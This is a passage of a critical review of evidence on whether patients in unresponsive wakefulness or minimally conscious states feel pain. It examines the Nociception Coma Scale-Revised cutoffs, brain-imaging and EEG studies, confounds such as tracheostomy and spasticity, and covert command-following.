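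The size of the laser wave had no significant correlation with the NCS-R or the CRS-R. One UWS patient scored only 1 on the NCS-R, for abnormal posturing, but had a wave of 20 microvolts, larger than the volunteers' average of 15.5. The NCS-R did correlate with the response to tones, at 0.62. The researchers took this as a hint that moving away from a noxious stimulus reflects general recovery more than awareness of pain. With nine patients and several correlations tested, the correlation with tones could easily be due to chance.

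In *Cortical Responsiveness to Nociceptive Stimuli in Patients with Chronic Disorders of Consciousness*, Naro, Russo and colleagues (2015) applied laser pulses to the faces of 23 UWS and 15 MCS patients. All the patients showed an early brain wave, which the researchers attribute to processing without awareness. The larger wave that follows it appeared in every MCS patient but was missing in 13 of the UWS patients. The researchers then used a metal plate with tiny holes to stimulate mainly the slow C fibres. Six of those 13 patients still produced the corresponding late wave, so testing only the faster A-delta fibres would have missed their response.

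Again, the waves did not correlate with scores on either scale. One UWS patient scored 0 on the NCS-R but still produced both waves, though the faster wave was very small. de Tommaso (2016), in *Response*, lists artefacts, electrode placement and the choice of stimulus as possible reasons why results differ between laboratories. She also describes a study by De Salvo and colleagues in which slower waves were associated with worse CRS-R scores.

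Other researchers have studied gamma activity, fast brain rhythms that some studies of healthy people link to how much pain they report. In *Could autonomic system assessment be helpful in disorders of consciousness diagnosis?* (2016), Naro, Pisani and colleagues found that gamma activity, heart rate and blood oxygen rose after repeated laser pulses in MCS patients, but in only two UWS patients, both with high CRS-R totals. *Pain perception in patients with chronic disorders of consciousness* (2017) estimated which brain areas produced the gamma activity in 11 UWS and 10 MCS patients. It found partly preserved responses in all the MCS patients and again in two UWS patients. Those two showed only reflex behaviour, but had strong activity in limbic areas, which are involved in emotion.

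The 2017 paper concludes that some UWS patients may perceive the affective side of a noxious stimulus. This conclusion holds only if gamma and limbic activity are signs of feeling. De Tommaso warned that there was no definitive evidence that gamma rhythms reflect pain rather than the processing of any striking stimulus, and that a brain may reorganise after injury in ways that change what its rhythms indicate.

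### Inferring pain from an active area

Researchers can cause pain in healthy people and observe which brain areas respond. When a patient cannot report pain, they have to infer it from activity in those areas. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, and it is weaker the more often the same areas are active in people who feel no pain.

The likelihood ratio used earlier for the NCS-R illustrates the problem. In the 2013 study, the affective regions responded in 9 of the 15 volunteers who reported pain, or 60%. Suppose a harmless touch activates those regions in 30% of people, a number invented for this example. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and activity would raise a 50% probability of pain to 67%. If harmless touches activated the regions as often as painful ones, the ratio would be 1 and activity would not change the probability of pain.

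All four PET and MRI studies compared the noxious stimulus with rest, so none of them measured the second percentage in patients. Markl and colleagues name a comparison with touch as the next step. The bedside test is better designed than the scans in this respect, because its validation studies at least included a tap.

Other studies suggest that the ratio is low. In 2011, André Mouraux and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers while giving them painful stimuli, harmless touches, sounds and flashes of light. Most of the pain matrix responded to all four, and it responded more strongly the more a stimulus stood out, whether or not it hurt. In the 2015 laser study, tones, checkerboards and harmless pulses produced EEG waves in healthy volunteers much like those produced by the laser. One interpretation is that the pain matrix detects salience, meaning anything that demands attention, including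 pain.

In 2016, Tim Salomons and colleagues applied normally painful pinpricks to four healthy people and two people born unable to feel pain. The pinpricks activated the pain matrix in both groups. Two people are a small sample, but one clear case is enough to show that this pattern of activity can occur without pain.

De Tommaso and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which the pain matrix of some patients with UWS responded to recordings of other people crying out in pain, although nobody had touched the patients. Such responses can also occur during unconsciousness. Boly and colleagues mention a PET study in which a painful stimulus activated the insula of healthy volunteers under general anaesthesia. The anaesthesia researchers attributed the activation to the control of bodily functions such as heart rate.

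Pain can occur without the brain areas thought to produce its unpleasantness. In 2016 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described a man with extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. He still reported pain, grimaced and pulled away, and at times he seemed to find pain more distressing than other people do. The researchers suggested that these areas regulate pain more than they produce it.

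The 2013 data show a less dramatic version of the same finding. Six of the 15 healthy volunteers had no response in the anterior insula or the anterior cingulate cortex, including the two who gave the highest pain ratings, 6 and 7 out of 10. The volunteers' pain ratings did not correlate with the strength of the brain response. Markl and colleagues think age may explain the missing responses, since these six were on average 18 years older than the others. But all six could report their pain, which a UWS patient with the same scan result could not do.

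### Connectivity, pain signatures and probability

Boly and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They based their conclusion on combined responses in sensory, affective, parietal and prefrontal areas with preserved connections between them, rather than on the insula alone. In their view, joint activity in the sensory cortex and these parietal and prefrontal areas seems both necessary and sufficient for conscious perception.

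If they are right, connectivity is evidence that the patient is conscious of the stimulus. It does not show that the stimulus hurts, because a loud noise might engage the same network. But nearly everyone who is conscious of a current that strong finds it unpleasant. This is a reasonable argument that MCS patients feel pain, and it does not require any brain region to be specific to pain. The argument is weaker than it would be for a healthy person because brain damage may change how a stimulus feels. The MCS patients' primary somatosensory cortex was poorly connected to areas involved in thinking about oneself, and Boly and colleagues suggest that the patients' perception of pain may have been preserved but different from normal.

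The argument also depends on their claim about consciousness. Someone who thinks feeling arises in the upper brainstem would not accept that a disconnected cortex rules out feeling, and might point out that the midbrain responded in every UWS patient in the 2002 study.

Another reply is that single regions are not specific to pain, but the detailed pattern of activity across the whole brain may be. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a computer model on brain scans of healthy people to find the pattern that best predicted how much pain they reported from heat on the forearm. In new volunteers, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with sensitivity and specificity above 90%, and it weakened when volunteers received an opioid painkiller. This is a much better test than insula activity because the researchers checked it against both self-report and a painless stimulus.

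Applying such a signature to patients is harder because the model relies on each part of the brain being in its usual place and having its usual function. Many UWS patients have severe atrophy, and in most patients in the 2015 EEG study the waves had an unusual distribution over the scalp, perhaps because other areas had taken over from damaged ones. A patient in pain might therefore lack the signature. Its presence would be good evidence that the patient's brain was processing the stimulus as it does in people who report pain. But the model was trained on data from conscious people, so researchers would also need to know whether the pattern persists when consciousness is lost, for example under anaesthesia.

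In their 2026 position paper, Contrada and colleagues accept most of the criticism of the pain matrix and therefore treat each finding as making pain more or less probable. A response confined to the brainstem, thalamus and primary somatosensory cortex shows that the signal reached the brain. A wider response that includes the insula, the cingulate cortex and the parietal and prefrontal areas makes conscious pain more plausible, especially in MCS, but does not demonstrate it.

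This seems the right way to use the scans, though it doesn't specify how large each adjustment should be. Contrada and colleagues give no likelihood ratios, and nobody could calculate one from the patient studies because they lack a painless stimulus for comparison or a way to tell who felt pain.

A narrow or absent response should only slightly lower the probability that a patient feels pain. Scanners miss activity, healthy people sometimes report pain without the expected response, and Feinstein's patient felt pain without the areas in question. Boly and colleagues, who distinguished MCS from UWS most sharply, did not think their evidence justified leaving potentially painful conditions untreated in UWS. They recommended pain relief even if these patients feel nothing, because the body's stress response to injury can do harm.

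## Resting brain metabolism and the cutoff of 5

The cutoffs of 2, 3 and 4 only separate responses to a press from responses to a tap, and they were set without brain scans. Two studies from the University of Liège compared NCS-R scores with brain scans, and the second produced a cutoff of 5. Both used FDG-PET at rest. The patient receives an injection of weakly radioactive glucose, and the scanner shows how much each part of the brain takes up. Active tissue uses more glucose, so the scan indicates how much of the brain is still working, but not how the brain responds when someone presses a fingernail.

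### A link with the anterior cingulate cortex

In *Nociception Coma Scale−Revised Scores Correlate With Metabolism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2013), Chatelle, Thibaut and colleagues scanned 49 patients, 28 in MCS and 21 in UWS. On the same day, an examiner scored the patients on the NCS-R after the usual nail press. The team looked for brain areas that used more glucose in patients with higher NCS-R totals.

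A severe injury lowers glucose use throughout the brain, so the researchers scaled each scan to the patient's own average. Their result therefore concerns an area's glucose use relative to that average, not the absolute amount. The analysis also adjusted for the CRS-R total, the diagnosis, the cause of the injury and whether the injury was more than a year old.

Only the posterior part of the anterior cingulate cortex showed a significant link (Z = 2.76, corrected p = 0.018). In a sample of this size, that Z corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. The correction covers three small spheres the team chose beforehand, one in the anterior cingulate and one in the insula on each side. Choosing regions in advance limits the opportunities for a chance finding. But if the team corrected for each sphere separately, allowing for all three would raise the p-value to about 0.054, just above the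 usual 0.05 threshold.

Metabolism in the same area did not rise with the CRS-R total. Chatelle and colleagues inferred that the NCS-R reflects nociception and pain rather than the level of consciousness. This result is interesting because the two scales overlap so much at the bedside. The paper reports a second statistic for the result (Z = 2.84) but does not explain whether it compares the two correlations directly. A direct comparison is needed because one correlation can be significant and the other not, even when they hardly differ.

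Even a real difference between the scales would have more than one explanation. Chatelle and colleagues describe this part of the cingulate as a hub that links information about pain and other unpleasant events to the motor centres that express emotion and carry out goal-directed behaviour. The NCS-R scores grimaces, cries and reaching for the painful spot, so a patient with little activity in this hub might score low because the brain can no longer produce these responses, whatever the patient feels. Cingulate activity is also not specific to pain.

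The team found no effect of diagnosis and took this as support for the idea that some seemingly unconscious patients process more in the cortex than their behaviour suggests. Failing to detect a difference among 49 patients is weak support for that idea. Their main conclusion was more careful, stating that the results support a relation between NCS-R totals and "cortical processing of nociception". They called for scans during noxious stimulation to check this in individual patients.

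### How Bonin and colleagues arrived at 5

Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues (2020), in *Nociception Coma Scale-Revised Allows to Identify Patients With Preserved Neural Basis*, wanted a cutoff that would indicate something about pain and not only about the stimulus. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some UWS patients have low metabolism across the whole cortex, including the areas that process pain. These patients cannot consciously feel pain.
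2. The highest NCS-R total among them is 4.
3. A total of 5 or more therefore requires some processing in the cortex, and a patient who reaches it has a preserved neural basis for experiencing pain.

Two other versions of the study give the details and differ on some of them. One is a preprint, *Nociception Coma Scale Revised allows to identify patients with preserved neural basis* (Bonin, Lejeune and colleagues). The other is a later version in the first author's doctoral thesis, *Pain and nociception assessment and management in patients with severe brain injuries* (Bonin, 2022).

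The team started from a database of 209 patients, 50 of whom had a diagnosis of UWS after at least five CRS-R examinations. Three experts who did not know the diagnoses judged the scans by eye and found low metabolism throughout the cortex in 26 of the 50. Thirteen of those 26 also had NCS-R scores.

Examiners had scored these 13 patients after a nail press and again during physiotherapy that moved and stretched their limbs. The team used each patient's highest score, because stretching can hurt a patient with stiff muscles more than a nail press does. Two patients never scored above 1, three reached 2, five reached 3 and three reached 4.

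### The comparison with high scorers

Bonin and colleagues then matched the 13 patients by age, sex and cause of injury with 13 others who had scored 5 or more, and with 13 healthy people. They called the high scorers "patients with potential pain". The thesis lists each patient, which makes it possible to see how alike the two patient groups were:

| | UWS with low metabolism | Patients scoring 5 or more |
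|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at the bedside | 13 UWS | 8 MCS plus, 2 MCS minus, 3 UWS |
| Traumatic injury | 1 | 6 |
| Lack of oxygen | 7 | 3 |
| Breathing tube in the neck | 11 | 9 |
| Highest NCS-R total | 1 to 4 | 5 in eleven patients, 6 and 7 in the others |

The matching by cause did not work well, as the table shows and the thesis acknowledges. Lack of oxygen tends to damage the cortex widely, so the difference in cause alone could produce a difference in metabolism.

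Metabolism across the brain was highest in the healthy people, lower in the high scorers and lowest in the UWS group. The statistical test, a Kruskal–Wallis test, compares the ranks of all 39 people, and gave a value of 33.8. That is the largest value possible for three groups of 13. It occurs only when the groups do not overlap at all, so that their average ranks are 7, 20 and 33:

12 / (39 × 40) × 13 × (7² + 20² + 33²) − 3 × 40 = 33.8

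Every high scorer therefore had a higher overall metabolism than every patient in the UWS group. But the team chose the UWS patients for their low metabolism, and according to Bonin's thesis they also required the high scorers to have preserved metabolism on visual inspection. If so, the clean separation mainly shows that the experts could tell the two kinds of scan apart. This requirement for the high scorers does not appear in the preprint. Without it, the result would be better evidence, because the high scorers could have included a patient with a severely underactive cortex but did not.

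The team also examined the areas they expected to matter for pain, again scaling each scan to the person's own average. The high scorers had relatively more activity than the UWS group in what the paper calls the left insula (Z = 3.31, corrected p = 0.016), but not in the right. Their relative activity in the left insula was also higher than that of healthy people. This is possible because an area that has lost less activity than the rest of a damaged brain will have a high relative value after scaling, so a "preserved" area in this comparison may still be less active than normal.

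The anterior cingulate, the one area that stood out in the 2013 study, was less active in both patient groups than in the healthy people. If its activity rises with the NCS-R total, it should have been higher in patients scoring 5 or more than in those scoring 4 or less, but the team found only the left insula preserved in that comparison. With groups of 13, the second study could have missed a real difference, but it doesn't support the 2013 finding about the anterior cingulate. Bonin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that consciously processing pain requires both the left insula and the left anterior cingulate to be preserved.

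The preprint also reports that the left insula was still connected to the medial frontal gyrus in the high scorers. It gives this finding the same Z value, p-value and position as the underactive cingulate in the UWS group, which suggests a copying error. The published abstract and the thesis omit the finding.

### Where the "left insula" is

The insula finding also has a problem, because the reported peak seems too high to be in the insula. Both the preprint and the thesis place it at z = 44, where z is the vertical coordinate in millimetres. In a widely used atlas, the centres of the left insula's six parts all lie between z = −13 and z = 10, according to *Gender differences in functional connectivities between insular subdivisions*. Boly and colleagues, whose 2008 study supplied the coordinates for the search, labelled a point just over a centimetre from the reported peak as part of the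 parietal lobe.

A figure caption gives a different position for the same finding, at z = 12. That height is roughly right for the insula, but the point is about two centimetres too far towards the side of the head. It is also well outside the sphere the team searched, while the point at z = 44 is just inside it.

The search sphere may have been in the wrong place. In the MCS patients studied in 2008, the peak for the insula or the neighbouring sensory cortex was at z = 26, but both FDG-PET studies give z = 36 for the corresponding sphere. This could be a harmless misprint. If the teams actually searched around z = 36, they mostly missed the insula, and the area that was relatively active in the high scorers is more likely in the parietal lobe. The failure to find a link with the insula in 2013 would then also be weak evidence against such a link.

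### The untested assumption

The cutoff depends most on the first step of the argument, that patients with low metabolism across the cortex cannot feel pain. Bonin and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not test it in the study. If one of the three patients who scored 4 did feel pain, a score of 4 could also be a sign of pain, and the reason for starting at 5 would no longer hold.

Some evidence suggests that low metabolism usually goes with unconsciousness. Bonin and colleagues cite a study in which 32% of patients diagnosed with UWS had scans suggesting hidden abilities, and 69% of those patients showed signs of consciousness a year later. Preserved metabolism therefore seems to predict later signs of consciousness. The argument for the cutoff needs the opposite inference, from low metabolism to no experience, and the evidence for that is less clear. Liu (2024) found that 41%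 of normal cortical metabolism best separated UWS from MCS, with 88% of MCS patients above that level. The other 12% showed signs of awareness at the bedside despite their lower metabolism. Bonin and colleagues used experts' visual judgement instead of a number, so it is unclear where their patients would fall on that scale.

Anyone who places feeling in the upper brainstem would reject the assumption altogether.

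### Thirteen patients and a maximum

Even if the assumption is true, the second step rests on 13 people. None of them scored above 4, but that does not mean that no such patient ever would. Suppose that a proportion p of all UWS patients with low metabolism would score 5 or more. The chance of finding none in a sample of 13 is (1 − p)¹³. The highest p that leaves this chance at 5% is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

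(1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

The data are thus compatible with about one in five of these patients scoring 5 or more. The thesis reports that 11 of 65 MCS patients (17%) scored 5 or more after a nail press. If patients with low metabolism did so at the same rate, about 9% of samples of 13 would include no one scoring 5 or more.

The 2012 study adds a little support, because none of its 27 UWS patients scored above 4 either. If the two samples share no patients, the combined result of 0 out of 40 lowers the upper limit to about 7%. But the 2012 study did not select patients by their metabolism, and some may have had a well-preserved cortex. The decerebrate cat would score 6 on a strict reading of the items, which is another reason to doubt that a total of 5 always requires a cortex.

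A cutoff based on a maximum is also unstable, because it depends on a single patient's score. If an examiner had given one more point to any of the three patients who scored 4, the same method would have produced a cutoff of 6, and only two of the 13 high scorers would have met it.

These UWS patients would rarely have scored above 4 even if they had felt pain. The diagnosis limits their total to 7. If a breathing tube in the neck also prevents the patient from making sounds, the limit falls to 5, which the patient can reach only by withdrawing a limb and crying. Eleven of the 13 had such a tube, and UWS patients rarely cry after a noxious stimulus. Seven of the 13 had been taking painkillers, which may also have lowered their scores.

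### Pain or level of consciousness

Ten of the 13 high scorers were in MCS, and none of the comparison patients were. MCS patients generally have higher brain metabolism than UWS patients, and they also score higher on the NCS-R. The difference in metabolism between the groups could therefore come entirely from the level of consciousness, so it does not show that the score measures pain in particular.

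The left-sided result may have a similar explanation. Eight of the high scorers were in MCS plus, the group with signs of language. Bonin's thesis cites an earlier study in which MCS plus patients had better-preserved metabolism than MCS minus patients in language and sensorimotor areas. In most people, language depends mainly on the left side of the brain, so a group with many MCS plus patients might show relatively more activity there whether or not they were in pain.

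A better study would compare MCS patients who score 5 or more with MCS patients who score less but have similar CRS-R totals and injuries. If the high scorers still had more activity in the insula or the cingulate, level of consciousness would be a much less convincing explanation. The 2013 study came closer to this than the later one because it adjusted for the CRS-R total.

A patient might also need a working cortex to score 5 points because reaching for a finger or saying a word requires one, even if feeling pain requires less.

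### Sensitivity against a press

Bonin and colleagues also tested the cutoff in 65 MCS patients. The preprint reports a sensitivity of 23% (15 patients) and a specificity of 98%. The thesis keeps the specificity but lowers the sensitivity to 17% (11 patients), and adds the results for the lower cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Patients who reach it after a nail press | Patients who stay below it without a noxious stimulus |
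|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 of 65 (74%) | 48 of 65 (74%) |
| 3 | 36 of 65 (55%) | 59 of 65 (91%) |
| 4 | 23 of 65 (35%) | 64 of 65 (98%) |
| 5 | 11 of 65 (17%) | 64 of 65 (98%) |

Like the figures from 2012 and 2018, these only measure how well the scores show whether a press was applied, although Bonin and colleagues describe them as the accuracy of "detecting potential pain". They don't measure how well the scores agree with the scans either, even though the study was meant to get away from the comparison between stimuli.

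By this measure, there is no reason to prefer a cutoff of 5. A cutoff of 4 detects twice as many presses and gives the same single false alarm. The only argument for 5 is that three patients with low metabolism scored 4, and that argument depends on the assumption about what those patients could feel.

The low sensitivity may be partly specific to this sample, in which 74% of MCS patients reached a score of 2 after the noxious stimulus, compared with 97% in the 2018 study. But in the team's next study, a trial of painkillers, only four patients scored 5 or more. The team had planned to select patients by the cutoff, then added a second way to qualify because the cutoff was so insensitive.

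### The defence

Because the MCS patients in the high-scoring group could alone have explained the result, Bonin and colleagues also examined the three high scorers with a bedside diagnosis of UWS, comparing each with 33 healthy people. All three had preserved metabolism in the insula on both sides, and two also had it in the anterior cingulate. The team calls such patients MCS*, meaning that they seem unresponsive but have the brain metabolism expected in MCS. They suggest that a score of 5 could be a warning sign of pain and hidden consciousness.

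These three patients are the study's best evidence that a high score can add information to the bedside diagnosis. A doctor who relied on the CRS-R alone would have put them in the same category as the 13 with low metabolism. But every MCS* patient has a relatively well-preserved cortex by definition, so it is unsurprising that these three had preserved metabolism somewhere in it. To show that the score made a difference, the team would need to compare these three with MCS* patients who scored below 5. The doubts about the insula coordinates also apply here, since the team searched the same spheres.

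The standard nail press did not raise any of the three patients' scores from below the cutoff to 5. One patient scored 5 after the press and during stretching, but she had already scored 5 at rest. The other two scored 4 after the press and reached 5 only when someone moved their limbs.

The other defence is that the cutoff of 5 is deliberately conservative. Bonin and colleagues object that a patient can reach the cutoff of 2 by reflex alone, and they accept that a stricter cutoff will miss many people. They write that patients who score below 5 "may still be in pain" and should not go without treatment. The low sensitivity is therefore expected, and it does not count against using a high score as a warning. But a high cutoff is cautious only about claiming that a patient can feel pain, and a lower one would be more cautious for deciding whom to treat.

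They also acknowledge the scans' limits. Damaged brains are hard to align with a standard template, the patients' wakefulness may have varied, and a scan at rest reveals less about pain than one taken during stimulation. A resting scan can show that an area is active enough to help process a noxious stimulus, but not whether it did so when the patient grimaced.

### Below 2, from 2 to 4, and 5 or more

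At the end of the study, Bonin and colleagues write that patients scoring below 2 on the scale cannot perceive a stimulus as painful, that those scoring 5 or more probably can, and that researchers need to study those in between.

The claim about the lowest zone has no support in the data. The team looked for the highest score possible without a working cortex, which doesn't establish how low a patient in pain can score. The claim also conflicts with the team's warning that low scorers may be in pain. Of the 65 MCS patients in the sample, 17 scored below 2 after the nail press, and the same research group had earlier concluded from brain scans that MCS patients probably perceive pain. One of the high scorers, a man in MCS plus, scored 0 after the nail press and 5 when someone moved his limbs, which puts him in both the lowest zone and the highest.

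It is reasonable to leave scores from 2 to 4 undecided. Eleven of the 13 patients with low metabolism had their highest score in this range, and so did 37 of the 65 MCS patients after the press. A score in this range therefore does little to distinguish a patient whose cortex is barely active from one who shows signs of awareness.

The claim about the highest zone has some support, though less than one might expect from the cutoff. Patients who score 5 or more are mostly in MCS, and the three who seemed unresponsive had better-preserved brains than expected from their diagnosis. A patient with such a score probably has a cortex that can process a noxious stimulus. Whether the patient feels pain depends on whether that processing is enough for pain, which a resting scan cannot determine.

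## Pain that a low score can miss

A low score is evidence against pain only if the patient would probably have scored higher while in pain. To score a point on the NCS-R, a patient has to sense the nail press, be awake enough to react, and be able to move a limb, make a sound or change facial expression. A brain injury can take away any of these abilities, often without taking away the ability to feel pain. Low scores are common even among patients who show signs of awareness. In Bonin and colleagues' study, 54 of 65 MCS patients scored below 5 after a nail press.

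### Without a voice

A tracheostomy tube carries air into the windpipe through an opening in the neck. The air often bypasses the vocal cords, so the patient cannot groan or speak. Lejeune, Thibaut and colleagues (2019), in *Can the Nociception Coma Scale*, compared 28 patients with a tracheostomy and 37 without. After a nail press, the patients with a tracheostomy had lower verbal scores (p = 0.002) and lower totals (p = 0.039), but similar motor and facial scores. The evidence on the totals is weak because the team used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08.

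The groups also differed in diagnosis. About 61% of the patients with a tube were in UWS, compared with 22% of the others. Lejeune and colleagues still attribute the lower scores to the tube. If the diagnosis were responsible, motor scores should have been lower too, but they hardly differed between the groups (p = 0.97).

In the patients with a tube, leaving out the verbal items did not change the sensitivity of 71% or the specificity of 89% at the cutoff of 2, which here separates a press from rest. In the full sample of 125 patients, leaving them out lowered sensitivity only from 87% to 83% and raised specificity from 79% to 92%, presumably because some patients make sounds at rest. (The paper's abstract reads as if the 83% and 92% came from the tracheostomy group.)

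The scale therefore still works in these patients, but less well. Eight of the 28 scored below 2 even though someone had just pressed hard on their fingernails. Lejeune and colleagues recommend that examiners note the tube when they report the score.

### Stiff limbs, drugs and drowsiness

Losing the use of the limbs matters more, because the motor items contribute almost half of the average patient's points. Lejeune and colleagues excluded patients with limp, paralysed arms and anyone who had received sedatives or muscle-blocking drugs in the previous 24 hours, so their results do not show how well the cutoff of 2 works in these patients.

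Stiff limbs are much more common. Draulans and colleagues found spasticity in about nine out of ten patients, most often in the muscles that bend the elbow. *Spasticity Management in Disorders of Consciousness* cites a similar figure, 58 of 65 patients with long-standing disorders. These figures overstate the problem for the NCS-R, because even slight resistance in a single muscle group counts as spasticity. Severe spasticity in the arms, which could prevent a patient from pulling a hand away, affected 10% of the Dutch patients on admission and 12% at discharge. A stiff, bent arm can also earn a point for posturing, so spasticity may raise or lower the motor score.

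Some treatments for spasticity also weaken the response. Seventeen of the Dutch patients received injections of botulinum toxin, which partly paralyses a muscle without numbing the skin. A low score is harder to interpret in a sedated patient, because the drug may have reduced the pain, the reaction to it, or both.

Patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour, and a patient whose eyes are open may not be alert. According to *Assessment and management of pain/nociception in patients with disorders of consciousness*, pain may reduce alertness further by disturbing sleep. A patient in constant pain might then be too drowsy to respond, so pain could lower the score. This is plausible but untested in these patients, since the evidence on pain and sleep comes from people who can describe both.

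### A patient who can move only her face

Suppose a patient has a tracheostomy and four limp limbs. Whatever she feels when an examiner presses her fingernail, she scores 0 for movement and 0 for voice. Only her facial expression can add points, so her total can be at most 3. The table compares her with less impaired patients. The maximum scores for UWS are lower because localisation or intelligible words would change the diagnosis to MCS.

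| What still works | Highest total | Highest total in UWS | Cutoffs out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs, voice and face | 9 | 7 | None |
| Limbs and face | 6 | 5 | None |
| Voice and face | 6 | 5 | None |
| Limbs only | 3 | 2 | 4 and 5, and in UWS also 3 |
| Face only | 3 | 3 | 4 and 5 |

She cannot reach the cutoffs of 4 and 5. She can reach 3 only by crying, and only if the examiner accepts a silent cry. A grimace is enough to reach 2, but many patients do not grimace. In the 2018 study that proposed the cutoff of 2, about 22% of UWS patients grimaced or cried after the noxious stimulus, and 4% did so after taps.

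Suppose that she has a diagnosis of UWS, that her face responds as often as theirs did, and that an examiner was equally likely to have pressed or tapped. A score below 2 then lowers the probability that the examiner pressed from 50% to only 45%:

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.96) ≈ 0.45

For UWS patients in general, the 2018 figures put the probability that a low score followed the noxious stimulus rather than taps at 20%. For MCS patients in general, it is 3%. For an MCS patient who can move only her face, the probability would fall to 31%, since 58% of MCS patients grimaced or cried after the noxious stimulus and 7% did after taps. A low score from this patient hardly shows whether anyone pressed her finger, so it is very weak evidence about whether the press hurt.

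Staff could also look for signs that do not depend on movement, such as skin conductance, which rises with sweating. In healthy people, it rose more after noxious stimuli than after noise or pictures of painful scenes, and it tracked their reports of pain. A rise would show that her nervous system had reacted, but without her report nobody could check whether skin conductance still tracked pain after her injury.

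### Following commands without moving

In cognitive motor dissociation, only brain recordings show that a patient is following commands. To detect it, researchers ask the patient to alternate several times between imagining an action, such as playing tennis, and resting. If brain activity repeatedly changes with the instructions, the patient has probably understood them and chosen to cooperate.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest study, in which six centres in several countries examined 353 adults with the CRS-R and with functional MRI, EEG or both. Of the 241 patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in at least one brain test. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients in coma or UWS (20%) and 32 of the 101 in MCS minus (32%).

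The 25% figure may not apply to patients elsewhere. The centres did not recruit a representative sample, many patients had already survived for months, and the share with cognitive motor dissociation ranged from 2% to 45% between centres. The share also depended on how much testing patients received. Among patients who did not follow commands at the bedside, 46% of those who had both MRI and EEG tested positive, compared with 15% of those who had only one.

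The tests also miss many people. Of 112 patients who followed commands or spoke at the bedside, only 38% tested positive. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient with no detectable response who later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

A sensitivity of 38% means that the test misses 62% of patients who can follow commands. If a patient has a 50% chance of being able to follow commands, and the test wrongly gives a positive result in 5% of those who cannot, a negative result lowers that chance to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.95), or about 39%. A negative brain test is therefore weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands, just as a low NCS-R score is weak evidence that a patient feels no pain.

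EEG tests for covert command-following can also give false positives. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published EEG analyses and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no study commands. Three analyses wrongly classed 14% to 23% of the patients as following commands, and the other seven wrongly classed 7% or fewer. A spectral test from 2011 had the highest error rate. Bodien and colleagues cite this test among the EEG methods their centres had tried on healthy volunteers. It treated related measurements as independent, and correcting this reduced its error rate to 0.8% in new patients.

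Gorenshtein and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the patients in the original studies were false positives. The EEG findings do not affect the 11 patients in the 2024 study whose positive result came from MRI alone. It seems safe to conclude that cognitive motor dissociation exists and is not rare, but the share of patients who have it could be well above or below 25%.

### From awareness to pain

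Following a command is evidence of awareness, not of pain. Graham (2018), in *Can they Feel?*, argues that patients with cognitive motor dissociation can probably feel pain as well. He calls a being "sentient" if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. Awareness is necessary for sentience in this sense but does not guarantee it, so the argument needs further steps:

1. In UWS, the main reason to doubt conscious pain is that the cortical areas that respond to a noxious stimulus are inactive or cut off from one another.
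2. Awareness seems to depend on connections across the cortex, so patients who are aware probably keep those connections in the pain network too.
3. Imagining a task on command requires language, attention and working memory. Feeling is probably more basic, so a brain that can do the former can probably do the latter.
4. Patients in MCS are aware, and their pain networks are still connected.

Even if awareness requires connections across the cortex, an injury could spare the connections used for language and attention while damaging those used for pain. Graham notes that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness can occur separately.

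His conclusion is still reasonable, because nearly all conscious people can feel pain, and a patient would need a fairly selective injury to lose only that ability. Graham calls the evidence strong but "not decisive" and recommends treating these patients as sentient. A few patients have answered yes-or-no questions by imagining different activities in the scanner, so researchers might be able to check more directly by asking such a patient whether something hurts.

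Graham makes a similar but more tentative case for pleasure, which nobody had studied in these patients. Animal research suggests that basic "liking" arises in a network of small areas deep in the brain. The one in the ventral pallidum is the only one where damage abolishes normal pleasure in rodents. Brain injury often shrinks this region, but patients who are more awake tend to have less shrinkage nearby. The conscious side of pleasure may depend more on the frontal cortex, which is often damaged in these patients, although people who have had a lobotomy usually still like things. Graham mentions a man, unresponsive for 16 years, whose family had regularly taken him to the cinema before researchers found that he was aware.

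Hawkins thinks the focus on pain is too narrow, because a patient who is aware but unable to act may also feel fear or despair. The NCS-R is not designed to detect this kind of suffering, and pressing on a fingernail would not reveal it.

### Choosing a stimulus for each patient

Pressing a fingernail tests the response to one brief mechanical stimulus in one place. Reduced or absent sensation is common after brain injury, according to *Addressing Pain for a Proper Rehabilitation Process in Patients With Severe Disorders*. A patient with a numb hand may therefore score 0 after the press but still feel pain in a hip or shoulder.

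Formisano, Aloisi and colleagues (2024) tested an alternative to the nail press in *Nociception Coma Scale—Revised with Personalized Painful Stimulus Versus Standard Stimulation*, a study of 61 patients (36 in MCS and 25 in UWS) at seven European rehabilitation centres. Relatives and staff noted what seemed to cause each patient discomfort. The team then chose a stimulus that at least two people had reported and that consistently produced the highest NCS-R scores. For 19 patients, this was opening or closing a hand or moving a thumb. Others reacted to pressure on a bedsore or to movement of a broken arm. If staff found no such stimulus, they used the nail press.

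Patients scored higher with the personalised stimuli, by a reported 0.5 to 1.5 points on each subscale. Most differences were significant at the start and a month later, but none were after three months, when only 38 patients remained. The paper calls these figures mean differences, but almost all are whole or half points, which is unlikely for averages over so many patients. They may be a kind of median that leaves out patients whose two scores were equal, in which case the average gain was smaller.

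Many patients scored 0 after the nail press, but some of them may be able to respond more strongly to a different stimulus. In the earlier case, a man in MCS plus scored 0 after a press and 5 when someone moved his limbs. Formisano and colleagues sensibly recommend a personalised stimulus when the standard one produces little response.

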